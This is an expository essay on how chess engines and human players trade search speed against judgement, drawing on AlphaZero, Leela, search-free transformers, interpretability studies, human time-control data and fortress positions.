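The 1.33-million-parameter network fell further behind its teacher as both sides searched more, from 176 points at 25 positions per search to 258 at 250. Braun attributes this to deeper search amplifying the teacher's better sense of which moves to look at. The small network's training may also have contributed, because it learned from games that the teacher played without searching, and a search of 250 positions visits many strange ones that never arise in such games. Braun warns against applying the exact figures to the final networks, because this teacher had trouble converting winning positions and the training data had a flaw.

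Braun did not run the final small network at equal time. If it had the same 2.9-fold speed advantage as the earlier network of almost the same size, the extra searches would probably add about 80 points, since it gained 176 points per tenfold increase in searches. That would leave it roughly 300 points behind the large network at 100,000 searches. To match the large network's play at 1,000 searches per move, it would need more than 30 times as much time.

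## Neural networks that do the work of search

Braun's networks follow a method that DeepMind introduced with AlphaZero in 2017. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 900 times fewer positions per second, so its judgement made up for its slower search. But it had acquired that judgement through an enormous amount of search during training, which makes it hard to classify as an example of either speed or quality.

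### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero began with random weights and no chess knowledge except the rules, and it improved by playing itself. A Monte Carlo tree search, guided by the network, chose every move. The network then learned to predict from each position how the search had divided its visits among the moves and how the game had ended.

Suppose the network gives a quiet move a probability of 60% and a sacrifice 5%. The search finds that the sacrifice wins and spends 80% of its visits on it. Training then pushes the network's probability for the sacrifice towards 80%, in that position and in similar ones. The next search starts from better probabilities, so it can find things the previous one missed, and the network learns those too.

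Silver and colleagues generated the training games on 5,000 of Google's TPUs, chips built for neural networks, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. The fully trained version then played Stockfish 100 games at one minute per move. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, a lead of 100 Elo.

Chess programmers objected to the match conditions. The opponent was Stockfish 8, the 2016 champion, although newer development versions existed. A fixed minute per move kept Stockfish from saving time on easy moves to spend on hard ones. Its table of positions already searched was limited to 1 GB of memory, enough for roughly 100 million positions. Its 64 threads were examining about 4 billion per move.

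DeepMind addressed most of these complaints in the 2018 *Science* version of the paper. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 GB for its hash table. AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6, a lead of 52 Elo. That is half the earlier lead, but slower games produce more draws, and AlphaZero still won about 26 games for each one it lost. It also beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's time, while examining roughly 10,000 times fewer positions. But the two programs ran on different kinds of chips, so even this result doesn't give a clean compute multiplier.

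The 2017 paper also plotted playing strength against thinking time, from 40 milliseconds per move upwards. AlphaZero's rating rose faster than Stockfish's as thinking time increased, which Silver and colleagues took as evidence against the common belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better suited to chess. Stockfish's 1 GB hash table weakens this evidence. Longer searches exceed the table's capacity by more, so the handicap probably grew with thinking time and slowed the rise in Stockfish's rating.

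### Leela Chess Zero and the later matches

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so volunteers rebuilt it as an open-source engine, Leela Chess Zero. Leela has often played Stockfish in the Superfinal, the title match of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). It won in 2019 and 2020, before Stockfish adopted NNUE. Stockfish then pulled well ahead. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that Leela won 2 game pairs and lost 19 in the Season 23 Superfinal. After Leela's developers replaced its convolutional network with a transformer, it won 5 pairs and lost 9 in Seasons 24 and 25.

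*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) matched two versions of the same engine against each other, one using a transformer with 191 million parameters and the other a convolutional network with 195 million. The transformer version led by more than 100 Elo at all three time limits tested. Versions of Leela with transformers have also won a TCEC knockout cup, beating Stockfish in the final, and two larger TCEC tournaments.

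AlphaZero's victory showed that a slow search with a large network could beat a fast search with a hand-written formula, but not that it was the best way to play chess. Stockfish regained the lead once it had a network small enough to let it keep most of its speed. The two kinds of engine now combine speed and judgement in very different proportions, and are close enough in strength that either can win a tournament.

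### Playing with no search at all

A network like AlphaZero's can choose a move without tree search in two ways. It can play the move its policy gives the highest probability, which takes one evaluation. Or it can evaluate the position after each legal move and pick the best, which takes 20 to 40 evaluations, still without examining the opponent's replies.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far a neural network can replace search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in every position, at 50 milliseconds per move, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict each evaluation directly from the position and the move. To play, the transformer scores all the legal moves and picks the one with the highest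 score.

Monroe and colleagues later ran a similar tournament with Leela's newer network. Both tournaments gave the 270-million-parameter transformer a rating of 2,299, so the results can share a table:

| Player | What it evaluates before each move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | the current position | 1,777 |
| AlphaZero, evaluation only | each legal move | 1,992 |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 passes down the tree | 2,470 |
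| Older Leela network, policy only | the current position | 2,292 |
| Older Leela network, evaluation only | each legal move | 2,418 |
| Older Leela network with search | 400 passes down the tree | 2,858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish | each legal move | 2,299 |
| Stockfish 16, its teacher | 50 milliseconds of search per legal move | 2,711 |
| Newer Leela network, policy only | the current position | 2,374 |
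| Newer Leela network, evaluation only | each legal move | 2,466 |

Search still adds 693 rating points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to the older Leela policy, but a better network can replace much of it. The newer Leela network, evaluating each legal move once, plays about as well as AlphaZero did with 400 evaluations, while using less than a tenth as many. Each evaluation takes more arithmetic, however, because the Leela network has about seven times as many parameters. The two ratings also come from different tournaments, and the newer one has a margin of error of 36 points.

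The Stockfish-trained transformer did much better against people than against other programs. Its Lichess blitz rating was 2,895 against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against programs. They suggest that the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. People also tend to resign lost positions, whereas the transformer has to finish its won games against programs.

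The transformer has trouble finishing games. Ruoss and colleagues counted every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so the transformer learned to rate a mate in three no higher than a mate in five. It can switch from one winning plan to another without completing any. To prevent this, they let Stockfish choose the move when the transformer rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish also evaluated them as winning. The system that earned the 2,895 rating therefore used some search in won positions. The transformer also can't see earlier moves, so it can't plan to avoid a draw by repetition.

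Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, argue that calling these networks "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence. The only substantial tests against people were online blitz games, where ratings run well above those of ordinary tournaments. Nobody has tested these networks against people in slow games. Slow games would be a harder test because people play better with more time, while a network without search chooses the same move however long it has.

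Miłosz and colleagues also measured how the newer Leela policy copes with forced checkmates of different lengths:

| Length of forced mate | Solved with no search |
|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% |

The network had to find a move that kept the forced mate at every turn, so longer mates gave it more chances to go wrong. It failed on two fifths of the mate-in-five positions. A mate in five is nine plies long, so a program that searches every line to that depth and recognises checkmate will find all of them. Thompson's Belle was playing at depth 9 around 1980, though it was far weaker overall than the modern network.

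Skill at such puzzles is also a poor guide to playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the network on puzzles alone, its score on their main puzzle test rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by about 258 points.

A good network may not need search, however, when a piece is slowly running out of squares. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), an earlier paper on Leela's transformers, shows the network advancing a pawn to trap a rook. The program in Berliner's 1974 example missed a similar threat to a bishop.

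An engine can also play well with a very small search if a network chooses which moves to consider. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine that uses a network to pick the three most promising moves in each position and searches only those, to a depth of five plies. It scored 110 points out of 200 against Stockfish limited to the same depth. Considering five moves instead of three added little, so the network's top three rarely left out a strong move.

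The five-ply figures that Hamara and colleagues report don't support their claim that their engine searched far fewer positions than Stockfish. Their engine followed up to 364 positions, and Stockfish averaged 338. To choose three moves in each position, the engine also had to run its network on the position after every other legal move, which brings the total to roughly 3,600 evaluations if each position has 30 legal moves. The result shows that a network can prune well, but not that the engine did less work than Stockfish.

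### Speed stored as judgement

A better network is a gain in quality, but much of that quality comes from past searches. Stockfish's 15.3 billion evaluations took 8,864 days of computing, or about 24 years on one processor. The newer Leela network learned from games in which an earlier network searched 600 nodes per move. NNUE's training also relies on past searches.

The four hours AlphaZero took to overtake Stockfish also seem less impressive when measured in chip time. Generating the training games occupied 5,000 chips, for a total of 20,000 chip-hours. In the match that followed, AlphaZero used four chips for one minute per move, so the four hours of training took as much chip time as about 300,000 moves of match play.

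Endgame tables also store the results of past computation, but they list the answer for every position they cover, whereas a network has to generalise. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer has one parameter for every 57 judgements in its training data. It solved 95% of its test puzzles, although only about 1% of them started from a position it had trained on.

A faster computer can therefore help a program like AlphaZero in two ways. If the network stays fixed, the program examines more positions before each move. If the program keeps learning from its own searches, it also completes more training in the same number of days, which improves its judgement. Matches between fast and slow copies of one engine measure only the first effect, so they understate how much speed can help a program that learns.

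Some quality comes from better design rather than stored speed. Monroe and colleagues trained small networks on the same data with different ways of representing how squares relate to one another. The best design was 83 Elo stronger than the simplest at a similar size. That gain came from people understanding the problem better, though they presumably needed fast computers to test their ideas.

Some of the teacher's strength is also lost, as the transformer that learned from Stockfish ended up 412 points below it. Search also seems to be an important part of the learning loop, because without it the network has no stronger player to imitate. Miłosz and colleagues trained the newer Leela network by having it play itself without search, and the best of several versions gained only about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8. The network was already strong and the run lasted only about 2,000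 training steps, so longer training might add more.

### Look-ahead inside the network

So far, evaluation has meant an estimate made without looking further ahead. This is true of Shannon's formula but may not be true of a large network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found signs that Leela's policy network internally takes future moves into account, even when its only input is the current position.

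"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" studied an older Leela transformer, which processes the board in 15 successive layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network picks the knight move by looking ahead, it should be using information about h4, where the rook will land on White's next move.

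To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position that altered the best move. They ran the network on both versions and copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. Across 22,500 puzzles, copying the numbers for the square of the player's next move in a middle layer was typically enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Copying those for the most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, would on average cut it only to about 37%.

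They also found a connection that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the one number that controls this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, could cut the probability from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple program to read the player's next move from the network's internal numbers. It found the right destination square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

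This is strong evidence that look-ahead happens in some positions, but the puzzles were not typical. Jenner and colleagues kept only those that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, and most of them involved sacrifices. Nobody knows how much of Leela's strength in ordinary positions depends on look-ahead.

They also followed only one line of play, whereas a search compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that a network compares lines. In puzzles with two good lines, interfering with the squares used in one often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also detected information about moves up to the seventh ply, though it was faint at that depth. The results varied a lot with the type of position.

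The network doesn't always play the right move when it finds it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the same Leela network would play if it stopped after each layer. Its rating was 609 after the first layer, 1,082 after the eleventh and 2,268 after the last. But in 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the right move and the final layer replaced it, usually with a quieter one. When the researchers adjusted the network to play less cautiously, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

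Even a one-ply search would have helped, because in 97% of the puzzles the network's own evaluation was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move its policy chose.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more striking example from the newer network. White can checkmate in one move, but the network gives that move a probability of 28.8% and gives 35.8% to a pawn capture that does not end the game. The researchers trace the mistake to the network giving too much weight to a defensive consideration. They also find that the network works on different candidate moves largely in parallel.

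Internal look-ahead is thus much less reliable than an ordinary search, which would never miss a mate in one. It also can't go deeper when more time is available, since the network has the same number of layers in every position. Ruoss and colleagues found that adding layers did not solve this. With the parameter count held constant, puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32.

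### How much search training can replace

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far extra training can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards of different sizes and, on the 9 × 9 board, varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes per move. Each tenfold increase in training computing let the program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computing per move, down to the minimum of one node.

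Since 15 is about 10^1.18, the rule for constant playing strength is

new search / old search = (old training / new training)^1.18

A program that searches 512 nodes per move would need only 512 / 15, or about 34, with ten times as much training. With 100 times as much, it would need about 2, which leaves almost no search for further training to replace.

Whether extra training to reduce search is worthwhile depends on how many moves the program will play. One of Jones's small networks uses about 500,000 arithmetic operations per evaluation, so searching 34 nodes instead of 512 saves about 240 million operations per move. If the original training took 10^15 operations, ten times as much training requires another 9 × 10^15, which the savings offset after about 38 million moves. For one important game, searching longer takes far less computation than training more.

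Jones was surprised that the exchange between training and search was so favourable, because a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position it might meet.

Nobody seems to have measured this trade-off between training and search in chess. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) extended Jones's work on training only to Connect Four and Pentago. The closest chess evidence is Braun's comparison of a large and a small network, which suggests that the rate might not be constant. Under Jones's rule, a given increase in training replaces the same multiple of search at every level of play, but the extra search that Braun's small network needed to match the large one grew with the level of play. This comparison tests the rule only indirectly, because the two networks differed in size and the small one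 learned by imitation. The games also differ, since Jones's best programs played 9 × 9 Hex about as well as a perfect player, and no chess engine is known to be close to that.

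## People with more time, and human-like networks with more search

An engine's gains from extra speed may not carry over to a mind that works like a person's. Two cases in chess are closer to such a mind. One is a person with more time, whose knowledge and judgement stay the same. The other is a neural network trained to play the moves people play, combined with a tree search.

### Rating the moves instead of the results

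Ordinary results can't show how much people gain from time, because both players nearly always have the same amount. If everybody plays worse in fast chess, nobody's rating falls. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, avoided this problem by rating moves instead of results. They had the engine Rybka 3 search each position to 13 plies and list the value of every plausible move. If a move is δ pawns worse than the best one, their model makes its probability a fixed fraction of the best move's:

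fraction = exp(−(δ/s)^c)

The numbers s and c depend on the player's strength, and Regan and Haworth fitted them to games between players of known rating. For players rated 2,700, s is 0.078 and c is 0.503, so a move one pawn worse than the best is about 37 times less likely. For players rated 1,600, such a move is only about 9 times less likely. The model can also estimate the best-fitting rating for the moves in any set of games.

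### What a doubling of human time is worth

*Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) applied a later version of the model to games at different speeds. The last column is calculated from the others and assumes that standard games allow 150 minutes.

| Type of game | Minutes per player for 60 moves | Quality of moves | Gain per doubling from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz | 5 | 575 Elo below standard | – |
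| Rapid | 25 | 240 Elo below standard | 144 |
| Standard | 150 | standard | 93 |

The two measured losses each have a margin of error of about 25 points, so the decline from 144 to 93 is probably real. *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (Regan, 2018) had earlier given preliminary losses of 200 to 210 points for rapid games of about 35 minutes and 280 to 290 for games of about 25 minutes. Those figures imply 95 to 112 points per doubling. People therefore seem to gain around 100 points when their time doubles between rapid and standard chess, the same gain as in Newborn's old rule for programs.

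By this measure, a champion rated 2,850 with five minutes for the whole game plays about as well as a master rated 2,275 with two and a half hours, so thirty times as much thinking time makes up for 575 rating points. De Groot, the psychologist who had chess masters think aloud, thought the gap could be much larger. He wrote that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long.

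Individuals may differ. Magnus Carlsen's moves in the rapid tiebreak of the 2018 world championship earned a rating of 2,945, above his standard rating, and those in the 2016 tiebreak earned 2,835. But the margins of error are 190 and 250 points, respectively. Regan also concedes, in reply to a reader, that a player's figures often come out too high when the opponent collapses.

People gained more from extra time than the programs of the 1990s did. Going from 5 minutes to 150 is 4.9 doublings. At 80 rating points per doubling, Hyatt's Crafty would have gained about 390 points, compared with 575 for a person. A program level with a champion at blitz would therefore have been nearly 200 points behind at the standard pace. This fits the order in which people lost to machines. A program on an ordinary PC knocked Kasparov out of a rapid tournament in 1994, while IBM needed a supercomputer to beat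 him in standard games three years later.

It is tempting to extend the table. A person who thought a thousand times faster under a standard clock would have ten more doublings:

| If the value of each further doubling… | Total gain from ten doublings |
|---|---|
| stays at 93 points | about 930 |
| keeps shrinking by the same percentage as in the first table | about 340 |
| keeps shrinking by the same number of points | about 100, all of it from the first three |

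Two measured steps are too few to show which of these is right. Only the first possibility would bring a human champion anywhere near the ratings of current engines, as far as the two scales can be compared, and it requires the decline to stop exactly where the data end.

### Blunders in Monaco

Psychologists have long argued about whether strong players rely mainly on recognising patterns, which is quick, or on looking ahead, which takes time. If they rely mainly on recognition, having less time should make their play only slightly worse.

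Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst tested this in 2003 by using a program to find blunders in the games of top grandmasters. They counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. In classical games, with about three minutes per move, the grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves. In rapid games at a yearly tournament in Monaco, with less than 30 seconds per move, they made 6.85. When they played at the same speed without seeing the board, they made 7.63, though the difference between the two rapid formats could be due to chance.

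Chabris and Hearst called the loss from faster play substantial. Gobet disagreed in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, arguing that players who depended on search should have blundered more than they did. Thinking time had fallen more than sixfold, but blunders had risen by only 36%. Gobet also pointed out that a blunder count misses the small errors that often decide games between grandmasters. Without knowing how often weaker players blunder, nobody could say whether a 36% rise was large.

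Regan measured a loss of 200 to 210 rating points at the Monaco event, the Melody Amber tournament. In Regan and Haworth's data, the average error is 27% larger for players rated 2,500 than for players rated 2,700, so the increase in blunders is roughly what a loss of 200 points should produce. A search program would also have lost about as much with a sixth of the time, since 2.6 fewer doublings at 80 to 100 points each is a loss of about 200 to 260 points. So the blunder count doesn't show that grandmasters depend on search less than programs do.

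Kasparov's exhibitions against national teams are better evidence for recognition. He played four to eight strong opponents at once, and *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reports that he was only slightly weaker than in tournaments. Gobet later put his median performance at 2,682, when his rating was mostly in the 2,700s. At 93 points per doubling of thinking time, dividing his time among the boards should have lowered his performance by 190 to 280 points. But his results varied widely, and the middle half spanned about 200 points, so the median is not very precise.

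*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) compared players' blitz results with their overall ratings. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the differences in rating, although the players had less than 5% of the normal time. So the same people do best at both speeds. We can learn little from this about how much worse they all play in blitz, because a uniform loss of 575 points would leave their order unchanged.

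*The Effects of Time Pressure on Chess Skill* (van Harreveld et al., 2007) found that the less time players had, the less their ratings predicted the result, both in online games and in world championship matches. If strong players relied more on fast recognition than weak ones, fast games should favour them, so looking ahead seems to matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. Silicon Canals, a news site, mentions a study of about 200 million online moves which found that masters sometimes gained more from extra time than less experienced players did.

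### Why slow moves look worse

All these comparisons are between games with different time limits. Comparing fast and slow moves within the same game gives a completely different picture. Regan did this for players rated 2,000 to 2,200 at a world championship for senior teams:

| Time spent on the move | Rating earned by those moves |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or less | 3,235 |
| 30 seconds or less | 2,860 |
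| 5 to 10 minutes | 1,460 |
| 10 to 15 minutes | 1,235 |
| 15 minutes or more | 1,410 |

Players choose how long to think. They recapture a piece at once because no other move makes sense, and they think for ten minutes because they can't see what to do. This is why a good amateur appears to play better than any human ever has when moving within ten seconds, and about 2,000 points worse when thinking for ten minutes. Memorised openings don't explain the pattern, since it was just as strong when Regan left out the first 15 moves.

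As expected, players do worse when the clock forces them to move quickly. Those with three minutes or less remaining played at a rating of about 1,540, with a margin of error of 280 points. Even the top of that range is well below their usual level.

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, tried to remove the effect of difficulty statistically. They took 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games between players rated at least 2,500 and checked whether each move was Stockfish's first choice. They compared moves by the same player in the same game. Each extra minute of thought was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of playing Stockfish's first choice.

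They then controlled for the time left on the clock and for two signs of difficulty: how many nodes Stockfish needed to reach a fixed depth, and how much better the best move was than the second best. With these controls, the penalty for an extra minute shrank to 1.6 points.

Among moves that took equally long, each extra minute left on the clock raised the chance of playing the best move by 0.06 percentage points, or about 1.8 points for half an hour. When the time spent on the move was not taken into account, having more time left also seemed to harm play. Sunde and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from players feeling less stress when they are under less pressure. This would be a benefit of having time available, separate from any benefit of using it.

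They explain the remaining penalty with a model in which a player gathers evidence about the candidate moves and stops when one looks clearly best. More evidence improves the choice, but a player who gets strong evidence early stops early and is usually right. A player still thinking after ten minutes has seen only weak or conflicting evidence, so the slow moves are mostly those where the player struggled to find a clearly best move.

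An engine's measures of difficulty can't fully correct for this, because they don't capture what a person finds confusing. In Regan's data, players averaged 151 seconds on positions where the model predicted they would lose at least twice the usual amount, and 145 seconds where it predicted half the usual loss or less. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, 2020) used a better control, an engine limited to roughly human strength that chose a move in each position its players faced. Even relative to that engine, people did better when they moved faster, probably because the positions that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for a weak engine.

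*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) tests whether players think longer where thinking helps, using 12.49 million games from Lichess. For each position, the researchers compared the moves Stockfish chose after a one-ply search and a 15-ply search, and calculated how much the second move improved the chance of winning. In one example, the move from the shallow search captures a pawn with the queen but allows a rook sacrifice and a forced checkmate. The move from the deeper search avoids this by offering to trade queens.

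At every time limit, players thought longer in positions where deeper search improved their chance of winning. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when deeper search raised that chance by 40 percentage points than when it made no difference. Stronger players adjusted their time modestly more. So people spend more time on the positions where it is useful, which are also the positions where they are most likely to make mistakes.

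Russek and colleagues cite five earlier studies in which both experts and novices played better with more time, though they did not set out to measure how much the extra thinking improved the moves in their own study. In a related analysis of online games, a group led by Griffiths, who also worked on the Russek study, found that extra time led to better moves when a better move existed.

Comparing time limits is a much safer way to estimate what people gain from thinking longer, because the event's rules set the total time. It is still not a randomised experiment, since people may prepare differently or take more risks in fast games.

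### Days per move and crowds of players

Correspondence chess gives people days to think about each move. Before computers played well, this was the nearest thing to a player running hundreds of times faster than normal. Berliner won the world correspondence title in the 1960s, though he was never a grandmaster in ordinary chess. His results suggest that patience and careful analysis can produce play well above a person's usual level, but correspondence ratings come from a separate group of players, so nobody can convert the difference into Elo per doubling of thinking time.

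Correspondence players can also move the pieces around on a board, write down their analysis and look things up, while tournament players have to hold every line in memory and lose track of some. Part of correspondence players' advantage therefore comes from better tools, which speeding up a mind would not provide.

Modern correspondence chess is even harder to interpret. The international federation allows engines, and nearly every top-level game now ends in a draw. For some years after Deep Blue, many people believed that an expert who directed an engine's analysis for days would beat the same engine left running alone. They argued that humans search more selectively, so their analysis keeps improving after the exponential growth of the game tree has slowed the engine's progress. This is plausible and fits the evidence that people gained more than programs from slower games, but nobody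 seems to have tested it under controlled conditions.

Games between a champion and a crowd add more people as well as more time. In 1999, Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people, who had a day to vote on each move. He won after four months and 62 moves. Viswanathan Anand beat nearly 70,000 people in 2024, and in 2025 Carlsen drew with about 143,000 in a variant that shuffles the starting position.

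These games reveal little about speed, because the champion also had a day for each move, but they are better evidence that adding players is a poor substitute for quality. If doubling the number of players were worth even 20 points, 143,000 people would have gained more than 340 points over a typical member, which would still have left most of them far below Carlsen. In practice the crowd followed the analysis of a few strong players, so it probably played more like its best members than its average one.

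Engine use also makes the result harder to interpret. In 1999, both sides had access to engines that were already strong at tactics. The website that hosted Carlsen's game forbids engine help, but it had no way to check whether the 143,000 participants complied.

A small team can do well against an engine if it only wants a draw. A comment under *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* describes an exhibition in which four people, led by a grandmaster, drew with AlphaZero by exchanging pieces as fast as they could.

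### Networks that imitate people

Nobody can give a person a thousand times more thinking time in a single sitting, but researchers can add search to a network that imitates human play. In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues released Maia, a set of neural networks trained on Lichess games to predict the next human move. Each network learned from players in one narrow rating band. Without any search, the networks picked the move the person played about half the time, compared with 35 to 40% for Stockfish. Adding a tree search made the predictions worse.

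Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues found in 2022 that this depends on how the search treats the human moves. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, they penalised a search for straying from what people would play. In its simplest form, the method gives each move a probability proportional to

human probability × exp(value / λ)

where the value is the search's estimate of the chance of winning, and λ sets how closely the result must follow human play. Suppose people choose a quiet move 60% of the time and a strong sacrifice 5% of the time:

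| Move | Human probability | Chance of winning | Result with λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 60% | 50% | 61% | 35% | 0% |
| Sacrifice | 5% | 80% | 7% | 58% | 100% |
| Other moves | 35% | 40% | 32% | 7% | 0% |

A large λ keeps the search close to human play, while a small one lets it choose the moves it rates highest. Jacob and colleagues found intermediate values that made the network both stronger and better at predicting human moves in chess and Go. This makes sense because people look ahead too. A network that plays without search will miss some short tactics that most players would see, and a little search finds them.

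The improvement in likeness can't continue indefinitely. In chess, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search with the human-trained network as its policy. Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues had shown in 2020 that this kind of search approximates a penalised one, with λ shrinking in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of passes down the tree. A hundred times more search therefore makes the pull towards human play about ten times weaker, which is one column to the right in the table. To keep the play human, the experimenter has to increase the penalty as the search grows, which gives up some of the playing strength that the extra search would have added.

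Allie, a 2024 system by Yiming Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, learned from human games to predict both people's moves and how long they think, and it searches more when it predicts a person would think longer. In online games against people rated from 1,000 to 2,600, its strength differed from its opponents' by an average of only 49 Elo. Versions without search, or with the same amount of search for every move, matched their opponents less closely. With search, Allie played about as well as opponents rated around 2,500, although it had learned only from human games.

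That is good evidence that search can add the strength that imitation leaves out. But these were fast online games, and Zhang and colleagues were trying to match people, not surpass them. An experiment that repeatedly doubled a human-trained network's search, and measured both Elo and likeness to human play at each step, would be much more informative about fast human minds, but none seems to have been published.

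A human-like network with more search is only partly like a person with more time. Its sense of which moves deserve attention comes from people, and so does its evaluation if it learned to judge positions from the results of human games. It therefore shares many human misjudgements, and more search will correct only those whose consequences it can reach. But unlike a person, it remembers every position it has examined, never confuses two lines and never gets tired. A person with a thousand times longer to think would also do things that the search cannot, such as forming a plan in words, noticing a mistaken assumption, or learning something new about the position and applying it elsewhere.

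Without search, a network like Maia is closer to the definition of speed superintelligence, at least within chess. It takes a fraction of a second to choose the kind of move a person needed ten seconds to find. But like the other networks that play without search, it can't use the time it saves.

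## Positions and handicaps that extra speed does not solve

An engine's rating is an average over the positions that come up in its games. In a few positions, an engine can search billions of nodes and still not reach a verdict that a club player reaches at a glance. These positions are so rare that they hardly affect the rating.

### Fortresses

In a fortress, the side with less material can't lose because the opponent has no way to break in. In a famous example composed by the physicist Roger Penrose, White has only a king and four pawns. Black has five pawns, a queen, two rooks and three bishops, which puts Black 29 pawns ahead by Shannon's values.

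But Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind Black's own pawns as long as White moves only the king and captures nothing. All three bishops move on dark squares, so they can't attack White's pawns, which stand on light squares, or the king if it keeps moving diagonally between light squares. So the game is a draw, and White can hold it without looking ahead.

A search has no equivalent of this argument. It examines continuations one by one, and Black is still far ahead at the end of nearly every one. In Berliner's examples of the horizon effect, a decisive event lay just beyond the search depth, but here nothing decisive happens until the 50-move rule ends the game, up to 100 plies away. With the branching factor of 1.5 that Stockfish's developers report, an engine that searches 50 plies would have to be about 640 million times faster to search 100. The actual speedup needed is smaller, because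 the same positions keep recurring and the engine stores its results for those it has already searched.

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tried variations of Penrose's position on a web version of Stockfish, which runs below full strength. Stockfish recognised the draw with one black bishop instead of three, but not with two, although the second bishop is as useless as the first. When three pawns replaced the second bishop, keeping the material count the same, Stockfish recognised the draw again. Adding a fourth pawn made it fail. Extra bishops give the search more pointless moves to examine, but the material count evidently matters too.

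In a won position, the score should rise as the search goes deeper and gets closer to the win. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) therefore treats a score that stays flat as a sign of a fortress.

Engines also misjudge fortresses in real games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a tournament game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. After searching 11 billion nodes, Stockfish still rated the position at +7, and its score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. Without any search, one of the paper's Leela-style networks gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%. So a better evaluation can recognise at least some fortresses immediately.

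### Is Stockfish a chess superintelligence?

The blog post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a blocked position in which White's extra pieces can't achieve anything, because Black can move the king back and forth and never has to capture. Stockfish rates White as winning until the 50-move rule comes within its search depth. Stockfish therefore doesn't understand every position better than people do, yet the post makes it about a 100-to-1 favorite against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. The post concludes that an AI could also defeat humanity in a conflict while remaining worse than people at some tasks.

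The odds come from subtracting a human rating from a computer rating, which isn't strictly valid, but nobody doubts who would win. The post's claim that Leela does no better on these positions is weaker, because Leela's developers have at least one clear counterexample.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the post's position on Stockfish 19, and the post doesn't name the version it used. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of tournament chess, reports that players sometimes doubted engines in closed positions before Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, which removed nearly all of that doubt. But players mostly care about positions they might reach in a game, and composed fortresses look very different from these.

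The best systematic evidence is a little older and comes from Zahavy and colleagues. They assembled 53 positions, mostly variations on Penrose's and other blocked positions, which a program has to classify as a win, a draw or a loss. They also tested Crystal, a modified Stockfish that has code for detecting fortresses and prunes less aggressively.

| Engine | Correct with 2 minutes | Correct with 20 minutes |
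|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30% | 32% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42% | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54% | 58% |

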